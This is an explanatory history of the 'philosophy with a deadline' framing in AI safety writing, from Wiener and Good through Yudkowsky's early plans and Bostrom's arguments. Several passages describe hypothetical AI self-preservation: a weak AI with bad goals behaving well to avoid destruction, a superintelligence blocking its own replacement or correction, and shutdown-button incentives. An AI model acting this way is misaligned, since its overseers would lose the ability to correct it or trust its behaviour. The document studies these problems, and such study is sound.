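# Origins of the "Philosophy with a Deadline" Framing in Early AI Safety Writing

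## What does "philosophy with a deadline" mean?

"Philosophy with a deadline" is a section heading in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines much cleverer than people by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The section comes near the start of the last chapter, where Bostrom urges thinkers to work first on the questions that need an answer before such machines exist. The phrase also fits an older and stronger idea, that people must finish a theory of safe AI, much of it philosophical, before anyone builds a machine that can do everything people can. By June 2026 the phrase was familiar enough for the news outlet Semafor to quote it as Bostrom's 2014 warning in an item on the demand for philosophy graduates.

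### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom describes such machines as having common sense and being able to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of problems. The definition does not imply any particular design.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) excluded Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it was good at only one thing. He also excluded the scientific community. It achieves more than any single person, but it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

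An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving their own design. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build a better one. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) noted that each improvement makes an AI better at finding the next one, which could speed up the rise, but that the easiest improvements come first, which could slow it down. They guessed that the rise would be fast, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed.

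Their paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the dangers of anyone building one, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not date this change exactly. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The institute used the term "seed AI" for an AI built to improve itself until it surpasses humans.

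Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and stay that way as it improves itself. Keeping the goals good is a large part of the difficulty, because a system that rewrites its own code might make a million changes in a row, and none of them can be allowed to have a catastrophic effect.

Alignment, the later and broader term, means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served one company would therefore be aligned with that company, but might be far from Friendly.

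### Four claims

The idea that the theory has to come before the machine rests on four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

1. Someone will probably build AGI.
2. Its builders will need a theory of what it should want.
3. Nobody will be able to correct a mistake in the first powerful system.
4. Part of the missing theory is philosophy.

The claim that someone will probably build AGI does not include a date. In his preface, Bostrom called it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would arrive this century, but said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Yudkowsky and colleagues were at least as cautious. They wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades, but nobody could rule it out either. With so much at stake, they thought it best to plan for the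 possibility.

A person can accept all that and still think nothing useful can be done yet. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, took this position in an interview reprinted at length in *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, which may be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which nobody can productively work on now. The range of opinion has shifted considerably since then. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together the forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought a plan was needed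 at either probability, which is the 2010 argument with much shorter dates.

Builders need a theory of what an AI should want if good goals don't automatically come with intelligence, and Bostrom had already said in 2003 that they wouldn't. As far as he could see, a superintelligence might have the goal of serving humanity or of making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the likely danger was indifference rather than malice, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI might have other uses for the same resources.

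They also rejected the idea that programmers could build the AI first and add a conscience afterwards. In their example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone killed. For the same reason, an AI that can predict the results of changing its own goals will usually keep them. The builders therefore have to choose the right goals at the start, which is hard because human values are very complicated and nobody can identify all of them by introspection.

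The deadline comes from the claim that nobody will be able to correct a mistake. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that if people start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. Bostrom quotes this passage in his notes, and himself claims that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

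Yudkowsky and colleagues gave two reasons why people might not catch the fault earlier. First, a weak AI with bad goals could have a motive to behave well, since it could not pursue those goals if somebody destroyed it. Its good behaviour would therefore be little evidence that its goals are good. Second, AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability faster than researchers and policy-makers can devise safeguards.

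The obvious answer is an off switch, but an AI may have reasons to interfere with it. Burden summarises work by Nate Soares and colleagues on an AI that assigns a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome, including being shut down. If the value of shutdown is too low, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the AI has a reason to make them press it. Making shutdown exactly as valuable as continuing to run also fails, because the AI then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things turn out very well. Builders therefore cannot assume that an AI will accept correction, although these problems do not prove that a correctable AI is impossible.

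The deadline depends on the third claim, that people could not correct the first powerful system. If they could, its designers would notice that its goals were wrong, stop it, change the goals and try again, and much of the theory could grow out of the failures. A good theory would still be useful, especially early on, but it would not have to be ready before the first powerful system was built.

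Let T be the day the theory is complete, and B the day someone first builds an AI that nobody can correct if its goals are wrong. B is the deadline, so the requirement is T < B. If people can always make corrections, B never comes and there is no deadline. B is also distinct from the arrival of AGI, since AGI could arrive before B if people could still change its goals. If correction works for some years and then stops working, the deadline comes later but still exists.

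Bringing T forward or pushing B back would improve the odds. Yudkowsky and colleagues chose to bring T forward because they expected the benefits of AI, and the competitive advantage it would give, to make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce.

The remaining claim is that some of the work left to do on the theory is philosophy. Getting a machine to pursue a given goal sounds like engineering or mathematics, but deciding which goal to give it does not. Yudkowsky and colleagues asked readers to imagine an AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800, which might today be fighting to bring back slavery. Most people regard the moral changes since 1800 as progress and expect more, so a fixed list of values looks like a mistake. Letting the values drift would be a bigger mistake, because most random changes are for the worse. The programmers therefore need a way to tell which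 changes are improvements, and moral philosophers have long argued about how to do that.

The 2010 paper suggests an AI that does what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does and could consider many more moral arguments. The paper connects this with reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. Yudkowsky had worked out a fuller version in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Burden points to one question this leaves open, which is how far people have to agree before their wishes count as coherent. More data about what people want now would not settle that. The philosophical work also goes beyond values, since Bostrom's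 list of components for such an AI includes decision theory (how to choose between actions) and epistemology (how to form beliefs) as well as the content of its goals.

Without the fourth claim, there would still be a deadline, but the work due by then would not be philosophy. If the unsolved problems were all about containment, testing, computer security and inferring what people already want from their behaviour, engineers would have to solve them before correction stops working. Yudkowsky and colleagues partly treated the problem this way. They thought an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. When they listed the research programmes they hoped to start, they called on computer scientists, neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and social scientists, but did not mention philosophers.

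### Three statements that people run together

A speaker can say "safety matters", "safety must come first" and "philosophy must come first" in the same speech, but acting on each claim would require something quite different.

A person can think safety is very important and still expect to do the safety work alongside everything else, or even afterwards. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google, and said that people had to make sure they used the technology responsibly. He also went on building AI, which was consistent with those concerns.

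"Safety must come first" sets an order. Bostrom opens his book with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. An elder replies that taming sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. The doubting sparrow wants a technique before the owl arrives, but in the fable that technique need not be philosophical.

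A current example is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. This is a strong demand about what should come first, but meeting it doesn't require a theory of value. Christiano also leads a research centre that works on alignment theory, as a backup in case today's methods fail completely.

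"Philosophy must come first" is a much narrower position. It requires all four claims, including a strong form of the fourth: that no amount of testing, guarding, or slow and careful release can get around the open philosophical questions. Anyone who holds this position is also committed to the other two statements, but the reverse is not true. A researcher or company director can call safety urgent, or even call for a pause, without saying anything about philosophy.

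### The main texts, 1960 to 2026

- 1960: Norbert Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*
- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
- 2004: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*
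- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*
- 2010: Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2025: William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*
- 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
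- 2026: Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*
- 2026: Paul Christiano, the Hinton Lectures

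## Which deadlines did writers on machine intelligence see before 2002?

Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge worried about controlling machines smarter than people, and two of them gave dates, but none asked for a finished theory of safe AI by a certain time. In 1999, Yudkowsky became the first to build a whole plan around a deadline, but his deadline was for building the AI itself. He wanted a superhuman machine as early as possible, so that it would exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

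### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, often with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

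He worried about speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they made, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. Being able to stop the machine doesn't help an owner who doesn't know when to stop it. In one of his examples, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. In another, a learning machine controls the weapons in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity already. Its makers would have to use a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

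Wiener's remedy was that people's understanding of their machines should develop "pari passu" (at the same pace) with the machines' performance. Together with his warning about being sure of a machine's purpose before starting it, this comes closer to the theory-first requirement than anything in Good or Vinge. But it applies to each machine separately. People need some understanding of a checkers program and much more of a war machine, but they never have to complete a general theory. Wiener also set no date. He reported that friends of his expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, and declined to make his own prediction.

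Wiener saw that the difficulty was partly moral. He compared it to slavery, in which the owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, and he thought nobody could have both in full. A programmer who wants a very intelligent and very obedient machine has the same problem. Wiener described this conflict but did not propose a solution.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also wanted it soon, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He said it would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat this remark can easily leave out the condition, and the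 quotation site organism.earth prints the sentence without it.

Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would not need a theory of control before building it. The condition is close to circular, because a machine that answers such a question honestly and helpfully is already under a good deal of control. Somebody still has to make it docile, and Good does not say how in that sentence.

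Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition about docility, but was much less optimistic. As Burden notes, Vinge thought that physical extinction was possible if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity. He asked whether people could avoid it and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. A theory of safe AI would have been one answer to the second question, but Vinge did not call on anyone to finish one before the Singularity.

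The later writers knew these earlier ones. The economist Robin Hanson invited Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, the main theorist of nanotechnology, to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which he organised. The invitations show that they belonged to the same small circle, but not who got which idea from whom.

### The race against nanotechnology

Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Members of the Extropians mailing list, who discussed using technology to overcome human limits, took it seriously as a coming weapon. They talked about "grey goo", runaway self-copying machines that consume everything, and "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought nanowar was far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo.

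In March 1999 Yudkowsky sent the list a set of forecasts, which another member, den Otter (1999), quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* to dispute them. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a seed AI that surpassed people was 2020, and he expected nanowar before 2015. On the most optimistic view, his own AI project, Elisson, might succeed in 2006, but nanowar might come as early as 2003. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". The remaining 70% or more covered every way of failing, not just nanotechnology. He wrote that "we're dead meat" if people did not get some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon.

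Yudkowsky (1999) explained the reasoning at length in *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document he began the same year, where he called nanotechnology "the primary deadline". He expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else out, and use their advantage for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had several built-in features that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would have none of them. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and he could not find any account of the stages the technology would go through or what people could do with it at each stage. This is a large gap, because his argument depends heavily on which technology comes first.

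He estimated deadlines in CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is his best guess at when a technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current pace, without help from the other technologies on the list. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. AI would therefore arrive ten years after nanotechnology, but he thought money and programmers could speed it up relatively easily, so a determined effort could close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to accelerate than AI, so he gave up on developing it first.

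The target date for AI was therefore 2010, and preferably 2005. Yudkowsky said he chose the date because AI would have to arrive by then to come before the more destructive technologies, not because he thought it was the most likely arrival date.

In the previous section's notation, the theory-first requirement is T < B: people must complete the theory before anyone builds an AI that nobody can correct. Let N be the day the first nanotechnological war begins. Yudkowsky's requirement in 1999 was B < N: someone must build such an AI before that war, whether or not the theory is complete.

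### Why build it as fast as possible?

Den Otter thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of what the argument claimed. In this view, nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas people could not predict or resist a superintelligence, or "Power" in the list's slang. Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars, keep working on uploading there, and delay the Singularity long enough to become a Power too, almost whatever the consequences.

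Yudkowsky replied a few hours later and easily dismissed the last part, the Mars plan, giving it a probability of "effectively zero". He argued that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones would almost certainly be hostile too, and then only the first human to become a Power would survive as one. With six billion people alive, anyone's starting chance of being first was one in six billion, and even the best-placed person could not hope for better than one in a hundred. Everyone would also have a reason to sabotage everyone else, and the delay would give war more time to break out. He concluded that, almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile, a person had a better chance of getting what they wanted "if you create an AI Power as fast as possible".

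This follows from simple arithmetic, although it sounds reckless. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity survives until the AI exists, multiplied by the chance that the AI is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until 2010 and a 30% chance of surviving until 2020. If the AI has a 50% chance of being good whenever somebody builds it, the chance of a good outcome is 40% for an AI built in 2010 and 15% for one built in 2020. If the AI has only a 10% chance of being good, the figures fall to 8% and 3%. Building early is better by the same ratio in both cases, so the builders don't need to know how likely the AI is to be good.

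The calculation changes if preparation makes the AI safer. Suppose that ten more years of work would raise the AI's chance of being good from 10% to 50%. Building in 2010 still gives an 8% chance of a good outcome, but waiting until 2020 now gives 15%. The case for speed therefore depended on believing both that nanotechnology was about to kill everyone and that extra time would do little to improve the AI.

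Yudkowsky's reply was weaker on den Otter's first point, that superintelligence might be the greater danger. He said he would take his chances with a Power over "ravenous goo", since the Power might be kind and the goo certainly would not be. But this compares a disaster that has already happened with a technology that may or may not produce one. A fair comparison would be between the chance that nanotechnology leads to catastrophe and the chance that superintelligence does.

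Others on the list made the same complaint. In July 1999 a contributor to *IA vs. AI*, a thread on whether to enhance human minds or build artificial ones, said that causing a Singularity to prevent nanowar was like using a nuclear weapon against a riot. The contributor preferred to wait for uploading and then upload everyone on the project at once. The reply quoted in the thread, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that uploading would not reach the average person until 2060, while nanotechnology would be possible in 2015. Waiting would therefore mean preventing nanowar for 45 years, and the reply was that people who had never managed to stop war or drug use could not do that. This is a fairly strong objection to waiting for uploading, but a much weaker one to waiting a few years while people worked out how to make an AI safe.

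The deadline also shaped Yudkowsky's politics and his fallback plans. In the *Plan* he expected some governments to interfere, and advised supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. If a law was bad enough, he was prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, to China. If nanotechnology came first, he hoped that some people would survive in space stations, and he wanted a crude seed AI already designed so that someone could run it as soon as nanotechnology produced fast enough computers. If there was a nuclear war, he wanted the survivors to inherit a record of AI research so that they could try again.

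### The assumption about intelligence and morality

Yudkowsky suspected that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right, which gave him a reason to think that extra preparation would not make much difference.

In the message that den Otter quoted, he asked whether his opponents were certain that morality is subjective and that their own morality was correct. Unless they were also certain that AI Powers would kill them and that human Powers would be their friends, he thought, they had no good reason to avoid an AI-based Singularity. He was putting the burden of proof on them. If there was any real chance that morality is objective, a cleverer mind might know it better than they did.

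Later the same day he wrote that neither he nor another member would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to have "arrived at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". On this view, two minds with different initial values will agree once they are clever enough, just as two honest mathematicians with different hunches will end up accepting the same proof. The values that programmers put in at the start would then make no difference to the values the AI ended up with. So in the *Plan* he described a seed AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next, and he doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI.

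The argument works only if there is a moral truth, intelligence is enough to find it, and a mind that finds it acts on it. The last step is the easiest to doubt, since thieves often know that stealing is wrong. A superintelligent paperclip maker like the one Bostrom described in 2003 could understand every moral argument ever made and still aim to make paperclips, unless moral knowledge can change its goals.

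If the assumption were true, the machine would do the remaining philosophy. People would not have to settle what is valuable before building the AI, just as Good's builders did not have to know beforehand how to control their machine.

Yudkowsky did not treat the assumption as certain. In the message about arriving at the same truth, he raised the possibility that even late-stage Powers depend on how they began. A year later, in March 2000, a contributor to *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, another thread on the list, wrote that the biggest risk was probably at the very beginning, when a programming mistake could leave the AI's mind unpredictable and very dangerous. The contributor credited the point to the person they were answering. If the beginning matters that much, it is worth waiting for the work that has to be done before it. Yudkowsky later gave up the assumption altogether.

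### The Singularity Institute's first forecast

After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped the idea of building a seed AI through a large open-source industry. In a note added to the *Plan*, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources.

In October 2000 the Institute's best guess, published on its web page *Introduction to the Singularity*, was that its final-stage AI would become transhuman between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though a lot depended on funding. The probable dates fell within the target of 2005 to 2010 that Yudkowsky had set shortly before in the *Plan*. He had chosen that target because he thought humanity needed an AI by then, and had said that it was not the most likely date. An improved understanding of seed AI gave him a reason to become more optimistic,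 but the forecast still deserves some suspicion because it matched the date he needed to meet.

On the same page the Institute asked whether transhumans would be friendly to humanity. It answered yes for its own proposed design, and said it would not exist if it did not believe this. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had said he was not being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept. Now the Institute at least gave its design as the reason to expect a good result. But it had not yet built that design, and it did not suggest that anyone should wait until the theory behind it was complete.

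### Bostrom's argument about the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom made a more careful case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He said that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but thought that people would have to face them eventually in any case. If superintelligence came early, it could help with the other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and an adequate defence against them. Nanotechnology, he argued, would give no comparable help with the dangers of superintelligence.

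An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose that superintelligence brings a 30% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology also brings a 30% risk, which falls to 10% if a friendly superintelligence helps. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

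The argument does not depend on nanowar being only a few years away, so wrong dates would weaken it less than Yudkowsky's. People could also get the right order by slowing down nanotechnology instead of speeding up AI. Bostrom called the general policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones differential technological development.

But like Yudkowsky, he left out the effect of preparation. If rushing raised the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 50%, the chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. The fact that people must face a danger "at some point" is no reason to face it early if they can use the time before then to reduce it.

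### What happened to the forecasts

| Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by the end of the twentieth century | Nobody built one |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so by 2023 | Fairly general language models existed by then, but no superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999, quoted by den Otter | Nanowar before 2015, and 2003 at the earliest | No such war |
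| Yudkowsky, March 1999, quoted by den Otter | A seed AI that surpasses people in 2020, or 2006 at best | Neither happened |
| Yudkowsky, the *Plan* | A 95% chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 | Nobody had built Drexler's machines by 2020 |
| Singularity Institute, October 2000 | Its own AI becomes transhuman between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The Institute never built one |

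The failure of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is better evidence against him than humanity's survival past 2015. He gave the technology an eighteen-year window with 95% confidence, but it did not arrive, so nobody had the weapons for a nanowar. Survival alone does not refute his 30% estimate, because events with a 30% chance happen often and he put no date on that figure. By his reasoning, the best time to build an AI was 2005 and the second best was 2010, but missing both dates led to no losses from nanotechnology.

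Vinge's AI forecast was the closest, partly because he predicted only that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist, and partly because he allowed thirty years. In the year his forecast ran out, Burden described language models as the first systems to come close to being truly general-purpose, but said they still reasoned inconsistently and were not much use for practical tasks.

The Institute's forecasters were also wrong about how machine intelligence would be built. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky said that building a mind would take a huge amount of original design, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. The Institute's web page also denied that general intelligence would appear if people just added enough data or computing power. But from 2012 progress came largely from neural networks, a decades-old idea that became far more powerful once researchers could train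 much larger ones. Researchers did not need a blueprint of the mind to train language models, so they could make the models more capable without first understanding how they thought.

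## How did Friendly AI theory become something to finish first?

In June 2001 Yudkowsky still wanted people to build a Friendly AI almost as soon as the hardware allowed, adding each safety feature at least one stage before the AI would need it. By his own account he gave this up in late 2002, when he decided not to build anything until he knew it was safe. His reasons have to be pieced together from several texts.

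### What builders had to do in 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. He ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since they would fail once the AI improved. He also didn't want to lock the AI's goals in place. He thought the programmers would already have failed if the AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, so they had to give it reasons to keep wanting to be.

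His design had three main parts. "External reference semantics" made the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself. It took the programmers' statements as evidence about the right goals, so a typing error was just bad evidence that they could correct. "Shaper/anchor semantics" let the AI look for the principles that had led the programmers to make those statements. "Causal validity semantics" let it consider that the programmers might have designed its whole goal system wrongly, and repair it.

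Yudkowsky tied these parts to stages of the AI's development. The AI would need to treat its goals as guesses once it could resist changes to them, and to be able to doubt its own design once it was clever enough to have a philosophical crisis. Everything had to be in place by the time it had any real general intelligence. He advised companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI to build each structure one step early. For the content (what the AI knows about being friendly), they could follow a "90/10" rule and do the 10% of the work that gave 90% of the benefit. The Institute was trying to build a superhuman AI on purpose, so it meant to do the rest of the work too, two or more steps early.

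Programmers already had a deadline, because they had to finish any work on Friendliness before the AI became superhuman. They might not see that moment coming, since it depended on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much they had taught it about being friendly. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a limit on unchecked self-improvement. If a system normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, it should stop improving itself after 50,000 unchecked improvements and shut down at 51,000. He called this a makeshift and admitted that it would not catch an AI that became generally intelligent within its first 50,000 improvements. But he thought that even a primitive AI with this limit, a goal of Friendliness and external reference semantics had a "nonzero chance" of coming safely through a sudden rise to superhuman intelligence.

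He did not ask anyone to finish the theory first. He called one of his central conclusions very tentative and expected it to become more reliable once people were building research AIs. Ideally, an AI would be obviously more trustworthy than any human before it was released. Failing that, the extra risk of launching today's AI instead of tomorrow's had to be small compared with the risk that military nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI would destroy everyone in the meantime. A nearly skeletal system might then fill in its own gaps as it improved.

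The AI would also do much of the remaining philosophy. It would start from the mental equipment that nearly all humans share and reason from there as a human philosopher does. In 1999, Yudkowsky had instead relied on every clever mind finding the moral truth. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. The programmers therefore had to get the starting point and the machinery for self-correction right, but they could leave many of the conclusions to the AI.

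The document argues that more computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but doesn't lower the skill needed to work out a theory of Friendliness. Eventually any good hacker could build an AI, or somebody could create one by accident. In 2001 Yudkowsky concluded that people should build a Friendly AI early, while only the best researchers could build any AI at all. He expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the project, so a careful team would lose little time. If the theory turned out to be much harder than that, the same reasoning would support finishing it before better hardware made AI easy to build.

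### The change of mind

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky recalled what made him stop. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that the risk he had wanted to take would have killed him and everyone else if anyone had managed to build them.

He had noticed the problem of Friendliness before then and had written a very long document about it, but he said he had never felt that failure could really happen. He had argued that some risk was tolerable, that he could go ahead without full knowledge, and that delay would let less careful projects win. Now he thought a project could be the best in the world and still kill everyone, because being better than other projects would not make it safe. He thought the only safe policy for someone as ignorant as he had been was "I will not proceed until I know positively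 that the ground is safe."

In practice this meant he had to stop claiming he was ready to write code. He thought AI researchers found that very hard to do. Their colleagues respected working programs, or at least a company that would write some once it had money, but had no category for someone who intended to build an AGI and was still working out how.

Yudkowsky wrote the post six years later as a conversion story, and people who tell such stories tend to make the change tidier than it was. Some of it can be checked against *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001. He accused his younger self of finding clever reasons to proceed with incomplete knowledge, and that document's comparison of risks is such a reason. His claim that he had not really believed in failure is only partly fair. In 2001 he said that, as a "professional paranoid", he expected everything to go wrong at the same time, but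 he also said he hoped to look back and find that failure had never been close.

The date of Yudkowsky's realisation is harder to check. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader using the name Dynamically Linked quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002. He said he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, and would offer them his ideas if somebody provided at least $100 million a year. He said nobody was paying enough attention for that to happen, so the Institute worked on AI while computers kept getting faster. AI was evidently still his plan. The quoted passage doesn't mention stopping work or finishing a theory, and Dynamically Linked could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote it before or after his realisation.

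Yudkowsky was still working on the theory in May 2004, when *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. He joked in it that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but the insight took only two days. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". This is consistent with a change of mind between mid-2001 and 2004, but the narrower date of late 2002 rests only on his memory.

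### The chapter of 2008

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for an outside audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He had finished a draft by 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), two years before he told the story of his conversion.

Yudkowsky began by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In most subjects this mistake wastes time, but in AI it may lead someone to turn on a system they don't understand. He thought AI had a bad reputation because researchers had promised to build it and failed, not because it was difficult. Making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, but astronomers don't promise to do it. He also pointed out that nobody could calculate the risk of an AI disaster. There are no statistics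 from which to work out an annual probability, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no well-tested model that rules such a disaster out. He thought this made AI more worrying.

People misunderstand AI partly because humans are the only minds they have dealt with on equal terms. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with all humans inside one tiny circle because they have nearly the same kind of brain. An AI could be anywhere else on the map, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" will do, or to infer what one will do from what it could do. He called this second mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the argument that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. That argument gives no reason why the superintelligence would want to make them. Similarly, the fact that it could cure cancer doesn't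 mean that it would want to.

The builder has to choose one mind that he has solid grounds to expect will have good effects. Similarly, bridge engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will stand up, but their theory lets them choose a design that will. Yudkowsky thought the AI of his time was closer to alchemy than to civil engineering.

He compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average and grows if it sets off slightly more than one. In the same way, he wrote, there is a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in their early steps. But at 0.9994, a single improvement starts a series that stops after about 1,670 improvements on average (1 divided by 0.0006),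 while at 1.0006 the expected total has no limit.

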